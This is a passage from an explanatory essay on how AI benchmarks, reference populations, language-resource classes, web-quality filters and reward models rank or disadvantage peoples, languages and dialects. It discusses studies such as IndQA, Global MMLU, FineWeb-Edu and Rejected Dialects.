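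This is a serious weakness, because the method is meant to correct for narrow samples but works best for the countries that already supply most of those samples. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) gives a likely reason. Outside rich Western countries, fewer people can read or get online, and AI companies find it harder to collect what those people write. The models therefore have to estimate the abilities of people whose writing is scarcest in their training data.

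Going from a sample to the whole world is also a much larger step than the one the researchers tested, and the models' estimates for it varied widely. On UK Biobank, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the British success rates by 18 points on average, and Grok 3's by 41. Romero and colleagues report these gaps as errors, but a gap may be correct, since success rates worldwide may differ from those in Britain. The two models cannot both be right, however, and nobody knows which is closer. No model's estimates were consistently close to the original rates either. GPT-4.1's were the closest on ReliabilityBench and the furthest away on PISA.

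The researchers used these estimates to check the tenfold step and found that it held for few of the scales. For questions that mainly tested knowledge, each level up reduced the estimated share of people who could answer by a factor of about 5. The factor was 1.6 for comprehension and 32 for the length of the task. The smaller the factor, the more a question's level depends on the reference population. If the share who can answer falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the question moves up a third of a level on the length scale, two-thirds of a level on the knowledge scales and more than two levels on the comprehension scale. For understanding other minds, questions rated as harder were slightly easier for people by these estimates. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of hard examples, though the Sally-Anne task suggests that the ratings may also be wrong.

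The top levels have the least support from data. A question reaches level 3 only if fewer than 3 per cent of people can answer it, and school tests contain few of those, because examiners learn little about pupils from a question that almost everyone fails. A researcher would need to test tens of thousands of random people on a single question to observe success at level 5 directly. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* already plots some models beyond level 5 by extending their curves. Such a model may outperform all but a handful of people, but nobody has tested those people.

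### Whether the scales rank peoples

None of these papers publishes a score for a country or an ethnic group. Hendrycks and colleagues score two models, Burnell and colleagues use hypothetical ones, and Zhou and colleagues profile 15 language models. Romero and colleagues had results for many countries, but they publish only averages across all of them and label the tables as anonymised. They do name countries in the two TIMSS clusters, but there they report how well the language models guessed, not how well the pupils did.

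The method would allow such scores, however. Romero and colleagues write in their ethics statement that "we can still put groups of people in these scales". They suggest, for example, that the educated pupils in PISA might be above the world average in metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and below it in everyday knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with their defence of the scales earlier in the paper as a way to compare AI with humanity, not individuals with human groups.

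PISA already ranks countries by the reading, mathematics and science of their 15-year-olds, but another table could do harm by changing the labels. A low mark in school mathematics suggests that a country needs better mathematics lessons. If the same answers appeared as a low level of "logical reasoning", many readers would take them as a fact about the people, much as Yerkes took knowledge of English for native ability. Anyone could also fill in countries without test results by asking a language model to estimate the rate for Chad, for example, instead of the world. Lynn and Vanhanen filled their gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. A model's estimate would look more sophisticated, but the TIMSS results suggest that it could be worthless for many of these countries.

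Romero and colleagues reply that human data only "fix the scales". They compare the world population to the metre, which was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator. The fraction was arbitrary, but people could then use the metre to measure anything. Romero and colleagues think the choice of unit matters much less than how the instrument places those it measures.

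Choosing a reference population is only partly like choosing a unit of length. Converting metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so the longer of two tables stays longer. Changing the reference population changes the difficulty of each question by a different amount. For Americans, the missing word in "White Christmas" is easy and the winner of last year's Indian cricket league is hard, but for the world as a whole the order may well reverse. The metre argument therefore works where questions keep the same order of difficulty everywhere, and fails for customary knowledge like this. The order stays nearly the same for ICAR's puzzles, at least among the mostly American people who took them. On TIMSS, the correlation between a country's success rates and those of the whole sample averaged 0.83, so much of the order survived but not all of it.

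Their second reply is stronger. Every comparison with "humans" has a reference population, and if nobody chooses it deliberately, it will be a group such as 189 people in Britain and America or some graduate students. The method also requires no claim of inborn difference. The prompt covers schooling, health, age and forgetting, all of which vary with circumstances. No nation sits at the top of the scale, which has no upper limit and defines a high level by how few people anywhere reach it. In these respects, a world-population scale is less like Morgan's ladder than the definition based on American exams is.

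The same paper's impact statement nevertheless lists the main danger, that a "universal" scale may make one culture's schooling the standard of difficulty. The ethics statement adds that India and China could dominate a world average at the expense of small countries and minorities, as with the Samoan question. Researchers could reduce both problems by publishing each question's level for several reference populations side by side. They could also check the models' estimates by giving a few dozen questions to random samples in countries the tests have not covered.

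Romero and colleagues note that a world average includes babies and people with dementia, so it may be easier for an AI system to match than the average of a sample of healthy, educated adults. A company that wanted to announce human-level AI could choose a reference population that its system matched. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who checks the result and who may revise the threshold. Google DeepMind builds the kind of system its framework would grade, and Burnell and colleagues accept that an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

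*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same approach to deciding which jobs to hand over to AI. It warns that psychologists designed mental tests for a population of human adults, so the tests do not transfer straightforwardly to machines. The 18 rubrics avoid this difficulty by rating the task rather than the worker. An employer using them to choose software needs to know only the demands of the task and the abilities of the model. A human reference population is necessary only when someone wants to call the result "human level".

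## Tests of cultural and linguistic knowledge

A question that nearly every Samoan can answer, and hardly anyone else can, is ideal for a cultural benchmark but awkward for a scale of general difficulty. Designers of cultural benchmarks want to measure cultural competence, meaning how well an AI system knows and acts on the facts, norms and expectations of a community. A user in Chennai who asks how to behave at a neighbour's funeral needs a system that knows the local customs, and a high score in American law is no evidence that it does. But the designers must decide who speaks for a community and which answer counts as right, as Morgan did when he judged Aboriginal Australians from a missionary's letters.

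### How designers write and grade the questions

The cheapest way to make a test in a new language is to translate an existing one. Researchers made the most widely used multilingual version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by having GPT-3.5 translate it into 26 languages. A translated exam can show whether a model reads Telugu, but the questions still cover whatever the English-language authors thought worth knowing.

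Other designers start from material that a country already uses. The questions in *IndicParam* (2025) come from an Indian government examination. GPT-5 did best, answering 45 per cent correctly. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), one AI agent wrote factual questions from Indian textbooks and another checked them. Experts reviewed the questions, and the team translated them into 19 Indian languages. An earlier version contained questions on India's history, literature and politics in the same 19 languages and in English. The model scored higher in English, the language of India's former rulers, than in any of the Indian languages, presumably because it was trained on far more English text.

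Questions about customs and values need a different source, and many designers use national opinion surveys. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated 19 kinds of conduct from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged them for each country and topic. They then told each model to recall a country's norms on a topic and give a number on the same scale. Models scored higher the more closely their numbers followed the national averages.

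Countries with very different responses can have the same average. If half the people in one country rate divorce 1 and the other half rate it 10, their converted ratings are −1 and +1, which average 0. If half the people in another country choose 5 and half choose 6, the average is again 0. Mohammadi and colleagues also counted every refusal and "don't know" as 0, so a country where nobody answered would get the same average. A model would earn no credit for correctly describing one country as sharply divided and another as indifferent.

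The models' numbers followed the averages for Western regions (mean correlation 0.82) more closely than those for the rest of the world (0.61). The match was weakest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The researchers attribute this to the models' training texts, which contain less from these regions. This is probably the main reason, though if many people in a country decline to answer, its averages would also be closer to 0 than people's real opinions.

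### Six faults in culture benchmarks

The anthropologists who followed Boas stopped treating a culture as a list of traits long ago, but many benchmark designers still do. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, reviewed 20 benchmarks by their own count, though their table lists 21. They chose the benchmarks by hand to cover different types and do not claim that the sample is representative. They found that designers frame culture in four ways:

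- as knowledge, such as which foods people eat at a festival;
- as preference, meaning the moral and social attitudes that members of a group share;
- as dynamics, meaning how people adapt what they say and do to the situation and the audience;
- as bias, meaning the stereotypes about a group that a model repeats.

Most of the well-known benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, because facts and survey answers are easy to collect and score. Anthropologists are more interested in how culture works in people's interactions. A Tamil speaker may know how to decline an invitation from an aunt without being able to state a rule for it, and this skill is hard to test with a multiple-choice question.

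The team then looked for six faults. The table gives the number of benchmarks they marked for each.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, of 21 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking internet users as typical of everyone | 20 | Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, inherits the biases of Reddit's users |
| Treating a country as a culture | 6 | CulturalAtlas contains statements that begin "In Chinese culture" |
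| Treating a few annotators as spokespeople for a group | 16 | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey answers | 7 | MoralBench relies on a theory built mainly from Western samples and scores ethics by consensus |
| Assuming that everyone in a culture agrees | 6 | Social Chemistry 101 records people's differing reasons, but models learn only the most common answers |
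| Removing the context | 4 | CulturalAtlas reduces customs to trivia |

The counts are only a rough guide. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a benchmark of stereotypes, for leaving out the history behind them, but their table does not mark it for missing context. They describe NormAd as a test of etiquette in 75 countries but do not mark it for treating countries as cultures. Some of the criticism is also of features that a benchmark is meant to have. BBQ's stated purpose is to test stereotypes that matter in the English-speaking United States, so its American slant is intended.

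Still, the faults matter to users. A student in Kuala Lumpur whose parents speak Tamil and whose neighbours speak Malay and Cantonese gets little from a model that has learned one set of "Southeast Asian" norms. That model will get full marks on a benchmark whose answer key uses those norms.

None of these benchmarks ranks cultures, however. In the longer preprint of their paper, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) credit Boas with rejecting both universal hierarchies and lists of traits. The benchmark designers have kept only the lists. A designer who writes that Thais remove their shoes indoors has simplified Thailand but has not placed it above or below Norway. The benchmarks therefore resemble the work of Tylor and Morgan in how they describe peoples, but not in ranking them.

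AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage, from choosing the problem to interpreting the scores. They would keep nationality but consider it alongside religion, region, migration and class. Community members would help write the scenarios and check the grading criteria. Testers would observe how models behave in long conversations as well as how they answer single questions. They praise BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge from 16 regions in 13 languages, and SEACrowd, a Southeast Asian project with more than 400 contributors, as steps in this direction.

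Their most useful proposal is to record disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. Suppose 100 people from one town say whether a guest should bring food to a wake, and 60 say yes. A majority vote would make "yes" the right answer, and a model that gave the view of the other 40 would lose the mark. If the designers kept both answers and the reasons behind them, they could reward a model for explaining that families differ and suggesting that the guest ask. This method would take more work, and its results would be harder to turn into a single score. The team has not shown that better benchmarks lead to better products, and leaves that question for later research.

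### How much of MMLU depends on Western knowledge

Developers also use general exams to compare languages, and these exams contain cultural knowledge that they were not meant to test. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) measured how much of it MMLU contains. They drew 50 questions at random from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and 200 annotators marked those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. One such question asks which statement about American voters is wrong. Another asks about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American name for a small family firm.

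The annotators marked 28 per cent of the sample. Of the culture labels they applied, 86.5 per cent were Western, and most of those referred to the United States. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9 per cent of the region labels. In their introduction, the researchers describe all 28 per cent as Western-centric knowledge, but on these figures the Western share is nearer 24 per cent.

The share in the full exam is probably higher, because the annotators marked every question they saw from Moral Scenarios, which supplies about 6 per cent of the exam but less than 2 per cent of the sample. In that subject, the test-taker must judge conduct by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. MMLU's designers stated this standard openly, but a reader who sees only the final score will not know that some of the answers rest on American opinion. In the humanities, 68 per cent of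 questions depended on cultural or regional knowledge, compared with 3 per cent in science, technology and mathematics.

Singh and colleagues released the exam in 42 languages, with professional translations for 14, volunteer translations for 11 and machine translations for 16. They labelled the sampled questions so that developers could report the two kinds separately. But they added no new questions, so the Yoruba version still has questions about American voters and none about Yoruba history beyond any in the English original.

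They also ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions alone, and on the rest. In the abstract they report that the rankings change. They give the average shift as 7.3 positions on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.7 on the others, but their table of results shows that these are totals for all 14 models in an average language. The larger total is about half a place per model. In the 16 languages with human translations, no model moved more than three places. In English, four models moved one place each.

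| Model | Developer | Change on the culturally sensitive questions, 16 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta (United States) | Up one place in 11 languages, no change in 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba (China) | Down three places in 5 languages, including Chinese; smaller falls in most others |

The results do not establish that questions about America favour American models, since Google's Gemma 2 27B fell in seven of the languages. The mix of subjects could also affect the results. Science, technology and mathematics make up a third of the whole sample but about 3 per cent of the culturally sensitive part, so a model that is strong in mathematics would fall for that reason alone. To find the effect of culture, the researchers would have to compare models on culturally sensitive and other questions within the same subject, such as psychology.

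Companies now use the new version to report on languages. Anthropic's guide *Multilingual support* gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English. In an older Anthropic table, based on a similar translated exam, the first model listed reached 96.8 per cent in Hindi, 89.8 in Swahili and 80.3 in Yoruba, and the weakest model reached 52.7 in Yoruba. Setting English at 100 makes it look like the top of a scale, but the choice is reasonable here because a Yoruba speaker can see from the figure how much accuracy she loses by using her own language instead of English.

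### IndQA

OpenAI wanted a test of what Indian users care about. According to its *Introducing IndQA* (2025), the best models were already scoring close to the maximum on translated versions of MMLU, and most tests in languages other than English used only translation or multiple-choice tasks. OpenAI started with India because about a billion people there do not use English as their main language and because it was ChatGPT's second-largest market.

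For IndQA, 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions. They wrote them directly in 12 languages: English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Hinglish, a widely spoken mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten domains, including food, law and ethics, religion, architecture, sport and everyday life. IndQA leaves out 12 of India's 22 official languages, including Urdu and Assamese.

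The experts included a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster, a scholar who edits Kannada dictionaries and a Tamil poet who campaigns for caste equality. They know their fields far better than online crowd workers would. But they are also eminent, and a farm labourer might describe everyday life differently from a professor of architecture. AlKhamissi and colleagues' objection to treating a few annotators as spokespeople also applies here, although the panel of 261 is unusually large.

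For each question, the expert also wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of criteria with points attached. A model-based grader checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of available points earned. The Indian experts therefore set the standard that the grader applies. OpenAI's announcement does not report how often the grader and the experts agreed, which matters most in languages that models handle poorly.

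OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models of the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of them failed to answer acceptably. This left room for later models to improve, but it makes the scores hard to compare.

Adda247's *IndQA*, an article for Indian students preparing for competitive exams, gives the first results.

| Model | Score on IndQA | Did OpenAI use it to remove easy questions? |
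|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9% | For some questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | No |
| o3 | 28.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% | No |

OpenAI warns that its models may be at a disadvantage because the test consists of questions they got wrong. The test excludes questions that OpenAI's models could answer but Gemini would have failed. GPT-5's tiny lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore shows little about which model was better for Indian users.

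OpenAI had planned to publish IndQA results for newer models, but a year later its announcement still compared GPT-5 with models of the same generation. Current models probably do better. Scores are already much higher on translated exams. On Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, a leaderboard that uses a shorter version of Global MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 94 and GPT-5 scores 91, whereas GPT-5 scored only about 45 per cent on IndQA's Hindi questions. The gap comes partly from the removal of easy questions from IndQA. The content probably also contributes, since half the questions in the shorter Global MMLU are culturally sensitive and most of those concern the West.

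### Is IndQA a language leaderboard?

OpenAI published separate results for each language but said that IndQA "is not a language leaderboard" because the questions differ between languages. An expert in Telugu cinema and an expert in Punjabi music wrote different questions, and one set may be harder than the other.

Removing easy questions makes the problem worse. Suppose experts write 100 questions in Hindi and 100 in Telugu, and OpenAI's models can answer 60 of the Hindi ones and 30 of the Telugu ones. OpenAI then discards every question the models can answer, which leaves 40 in Hindi and 70 in Telugu, all of which the models fail. This removes the evidence that the models were better in Hindi. Any difference between a later model's scores on the two sets will depend on how hard the remaining questions happen to be.

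Readers could still treat the results as a ranking of languages, and some came close. Adda247 reported that GPT-5 did best in Hindi and Hinglish and worst in Bengali and Telugu, and said that this revealed gaps in the models. It also passed on OpenAI's warning that the languages could not be compared, although the warning undermined its own observation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* repeated the warning and did not rank the languages. A picture caption in Das's *OpenAI's IndQA to deepen focus to contextualise Indian languages*, in the newspaper *Business Standard*, carelessly described Indian languages as "being benchmarked", when OpenAI was testing models, but it did not rank the languages either.

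A test that uses the same questions in every language, as IndicQuest does, is better suited to comparing results across languages. But its questions cannot be as local, since a question about a Bengali pun, for example, no longer works when translated into Malayalam.

Indian organisations have built their own tests alongside OpenAI's. In August 2026, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the company Josh Talks launched a platform that tests AI systems on Indian accents and dialects, legal reasoning and cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Academics created *SANSKRITI*, a benchmark of more than 21,000 questions on the culture of India's states and territories. But *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian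 developers had not settled on a common test. Sarvam AI reports results on a benchmark of human preferences, while BharatGen reports results on *SANSKRITI* and one other benchmark, so their models are hard to compare. Indian developers can choose the test that suits them, unlike the people under a League mandate, who could not replace their only examiner.

### From "Left-Behinds" to "Winners"

Some researchers rank languages by how much data exists for training AI systems. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes. They counted unlabelled text, such as Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, which are examples with the right answer added by people, such as sentences paired with their translations.

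| Class | Name | Languages | Examples | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Warlpiri, Wallisian | Almost none of either kind |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | Navajo, Bhojpuri | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | Zulu, Irish | A small set of labelled data |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | Ukrainian, Indonesian | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled data |
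| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | Russian, Korean | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than the Winners |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | English, Japanese | Plenty of both |

Joshi and colleagues wanted to show researchers how few languages the field served. They wrote that the languages in their Left-Behinds class "have been and are still ignored", which puts the blame on the people who build the technology. Their classification did not depend on any claim that speakers of Warlpiri lacked ability, and a language can change class when someone collects data for it.

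The names nevertheless resemble Morgan's periods more than is necessary for a table of file sizes. They describe a race in which the Winners are "running strong and fast" and the Underdogs may one day enjoy "digital superiority". This metaphor implies that languages succeed by their own efforts, which contradicts the researchers' explanation that the others were ignored. The bottom group includes Warlpiri, an Aboriginal Australian language, and Wallisian, a Polynesian one, and Morgan also placed Aboriginal Australians and Polynesians near the bottom of his scale.

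The order differs from his in other ways. Japanese, Arabic and Mandarin are among the seven Winners. Irish, an official language of the European Union, is in the same class as Zulu. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists Frisian, spoken on the North Sea coast, among the Left-Behinds, along with Fon from Benin. Bhojpuri has tens of millions of speakers in India and Nepal but is in a lower class than Irish, which far fewer people speak every day. The classes reflect money, institutions and internet access. Colonial history helped to distribute these, but the classes do not match any old ranking of races.

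The broader term "low-resource language" has its critics too. Steven Bird, a linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, objected in 2022 to the idea that all languages lie on one line and that language technology should move the rest towards English. Boas had made the same objection to the single path. Many people use a local language at home and a national language for business and the internet. They may want help recording their elders' stories but have no use for a chatbot in the local language. In 2024, Hellina Nigatu and colleagues examined 150 papers that used the term and found little agreement on its meaning. Researchers applied it to languages with few speakers, little digital text or a history of government neglect, and these problems need different kinds of help.

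*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) describes a less hierarchical way to sort languages. It places 6,420 of them on a grid by number of speakers and by whether people still pass the language on, with classes from institutional to extinct. A small language can count as stable on this grid, whereas the six classes can only rank it as behind.

Researchers still use the six classes. Singh and colleagues drew on them to group languages as high-, mid- or low-resource. In August 2026, *Structural Silence* used the old names to place Bengali in the middle and explained its position by a cycle in which companies train models mostly on web text, so languages with more text get better models, which attract more users and more investment. English started far ahead. The explanation is sound, and researchers could keep the classes, which are useful for planning, but replace the names with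 plain descriptions such as "little text, no labelled data".

### Who gets the blame for a low score

A low score for a language or country can mean that the model needs fixing, but readers may take it as a judgment of the people who speak that language or live in that country. The test may also be faulty. Singh and colleagues point out that culturally sensitive questions are more prone to poor translation, so a model may fail a question in Sinhala that a Sinhala speaker would not understand either.

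Researchers who publish the scores almost always attribute low ones to the models or their data. *SANSKRITI* (2025) reports large gaps for certain Indian states and attributes them to the limits of the training data, not to any lack of culture in those states. Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the weaker results outside the West in the same way. When Khandelwal and colleagues called moral reasoning in Hindi and Swahili inferior, they too were describing the models.

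Journalists have been less careful, as a story about Polish showed in autumn 2025. According to Polskie Radio, Yekyung Kim, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpińska and Mohit Iyyer built ONERULER, a benchmark that tests how well models handle very long texts in 26 languages. In one task, the model has to find a number hidden in a long passage. Polish had the highest average accuracy, 88 per cent, and English came sixth.

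Bolanowski's (2025) Euronews report, *Polish to be the most effective language for prompting AI*, presented this as a discovery about the Polish language. Other outlets did the same, including Digital Watch in *Unexpected language emerges as best for AI prompting*. A United Nations University post had the heading "The Language Ranking Shockers: Polish Leads, Chinese Struggles". Do IT in Poland's *Polish Named the Most Effective Language for AI* paired the result with the claim that Polish programmers are among the best in the world, and concluded that the language itself "can outperform artificial intelligence".

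Karpińska rejected these claims in Science in Poland's *Polish language not ‘superior’ for AI prompting, researchers say*, explaining that the team had not studied which language was best for prompting. The difference between Polish and English was not statistically significant, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Brigham had himself turned small differences on a test into a ranking of nations, whereas here newspapers made the ranking and a researcher corrected them.

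The story is the clearest evidence that people read such scores as rankings of languages, and even as a credit to a nation. They mostly used the ranking for harmless boasting, and none of these reports described speakers of the lower-ranked languages as less able. "Chinese Struggles" comes closest, because it attributes the models' failure to the language, which "models struggle in Chinese" would have avoided. But a reader who accepts that Polish did well because Poles are clever has no good reason not to conclude that speakers of the last-placed language are less clever.

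National pride also plays a part in reports on the companies that build models. *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (Business Today, 2026) adds in its headline that Indian AI is also the weakest, and reports that only two of the 257 models on sale were Indian. This ranking of an industry may embarrass Indian engineers, but it is not a claim about what Indians are able to do, and the government or investors can respond by spending more.

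On this evidence, low scores on cultural benchmarks are blamed far more often on the model than on the people whose culture is tested, which is the most important difference from the old scale. But developers have a reason to fix a model's faults only if they expect to gain from doing so. OpenAI had a large market to win in India, and its score on IndQA rose from 12.1 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo to 34.9 per cent with GPT-5. A developer whose model does poorly in Fon may accept the result and do nothing, because few customers will leave. Fon speakers would then get worse service even though no one thought less of them.

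## Scoring the quality of writing

Text in languages such as Fon is scarce, but companies also reject or mark down text they have collected because of how somebody wrote it. For example, a pupil at an American high school might write, "My grandmother be up at five, and she in the kitchen before anybody else wake." This is African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. "Be up at five" means the grandmother is usually up by then. Speakers can also leave out "is", as in "she in the kitchen".

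Automatic scorers could affect this pupil at three points. If the school newspaper publishes her story online, a filter may determine whether a company uses it to train a language model. If she writes to a chatbot in the same way, the answer she gets will depend on a reward model that scored possible answers during the chatbot's training. If she hands the story in as an essay, an automated grader may mark it.

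### Choosing web pages that resemble Wikipedia

Developers train language models largely on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Much of it is advertising, spam and repeated legal notices, so they need a way to select pages. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used a quality classifier, a small program that learns from examples to sort texts into two groups. One group of examples contained Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The other was a random sample of Common Crawl. The program learned which words and phrases were more common in the first group and gave each new page a probability of belonging to it. Nobody had to define quality, because the program scored a page by how closely its wording resembled that of an encyclopedia, a published book or a news site.

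Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then matched the schools with census and education records. Larger schools scored higher on average, as did schools in urban areas with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect was modest. Doubling the typical home value added about one point out of 100, as did raising the share of graduates by 17 percentage points. But the effects add up, and by these estimates a school of 3,200 pupils in a wholly urban county, where 70 per cent of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 16 points above a school of 200 pupils in a wholly rural county, where 10 per cent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

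Together, these factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. When Gururangan and colleagues added race to the calculation, the share of Black pupils made no significant difference. On this evidence, the filter sorted writers by class and place more than by race. But teachers often help edit school newspapers, so probably few of the articles were in dialect. The study therefore cannot show how the filter would treat the pupil's grammar.

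The filter also measured quality poorly. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than amateur fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English that many foreign students take to enter university. The scores correlated only weakly with human examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on the topic. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 74 out of 100. Essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 5, probably because people wrote about their own holidays.

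In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves, and found that some "quality" filters in effect selected by topic. One set of hand-written rules removed 42 per cent of jewellery designers' pages but 16 per cent of counsellors' pages. Designers' sites tend to have pictures and product names but few full sentences. The same rules removed 26 per cent of pages from Northern Europe and 31 per cent from Eastern Asia, a much smaller gap. Programs that detect English could also discard English pages from countries where people mix it with other languages.

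### The educational-value rubric

Newer filters often start from a written rubric. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the most educational pages in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, using a rubric that adds one point for each level a page satisfies.

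| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on a school topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some material that bears on education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or badly written |
| Third | Coherent material, suitable for teaching, that introduces key ideas from school curricula, like the opening of a textbook chapter |
| Fourth | Clear and consistent writing, highly useful at a level no higher than grade school, perhaps with exercises and solutions |
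| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning, easy to follow and free of anything complex or off the subject |

Running Llama on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the team trained a far smaller model to imitate its scores. They kept pages that scored at least 3 and called the result FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens.

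Unlike Morgan's ladder, this rubric does not put the most advanced work at the top. Penedo and colleagues wanted to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts, so they told it to concentrate on what schoolchildren learn. A good lesson on fractions can therefore outscore a research paper. The rubric does not mention dialect, but several of its levels depend on writing style, and Llama had to decide what counts as coherent or clear.

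Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style affects FineWeb-Edu scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7 per cent of the pages crossed the cut-off for inclusion in the training data. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of the rise is defensible, because rewriting tidies up a muddled page and the rubric explicitly rewards order, but the pages contained no new facts.

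The two researchers also had master's students apply the rubric to 100 pages. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores rose most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Still, the small model was imitating a teacher model whose scores may have been too high.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language. The software detected it in about 0.03 per cent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's, roughly a thirtieth as much. Thirteen of the 16 filters tested were more likely to remove web pages in African American Language than pages in standard English.

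These shares are rough. Three speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the detected texts from an older collection and found its features in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. FineWeb-Edu's filter should discard such lists, so part of the drop is no loss. Two of the three filters that did not disfavour African American Language had used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which suggests that favouring text that resembles Wikipedia does not always work against dialect.

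Penedo and colleagues reported more direct evidence of this drawback. They trained one small model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts new text better.

| Tweets classified as | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 247 | 575 |
| White | 99 | 192 |

The filter made both kinds of tweet about twice as hard to predict, so its main effect was to make the model less familiar with informal English. The increase was somewhat larger for the African American tweets, but they were already two and a half times as hard to predict as the white ones for the model trained on FineWeb, so most of the gap came from the web itself.

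Developers elsewhere have borrowed the rubric. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using it, in the original English and in translation, to score Arabic pages. A scale written around American grade school therefore helped determine which text an Arabic model was trained on.

### Reward models and dialect

A model trained only on web pages can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If most of the people choosing were used to standard English, the scores may reflect their habits.

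In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They used computer rules to translate 1,843 questions, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American Language. Ten rules changed the grammar and ten changed spelling to reflect pronunciation, and speakers had checked the rules in earlier studies. They also used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets.

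| What the researchers compared | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| How often the better answer scored higher, in each variety | Accuracy was lower in African American Language for all 17, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average); the drop was significant for 12 |
| The same answer in both varieties, translated by computer | All 17 scored standard English higher |
| The same text in both varieties, written by people | 6 scored standard English higher, 9 scored African American Language higher, 2 showed no significant difference |
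| Answers to a question in African American Language | All 17 scored answers in standard English higher |

The drop in accuracy could matter for safety. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the number when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" For a question about putting down a sick dog, another reward model preferred a sympathetic reply, but it preferred a flat refusal once the researchers had translated the exchange.

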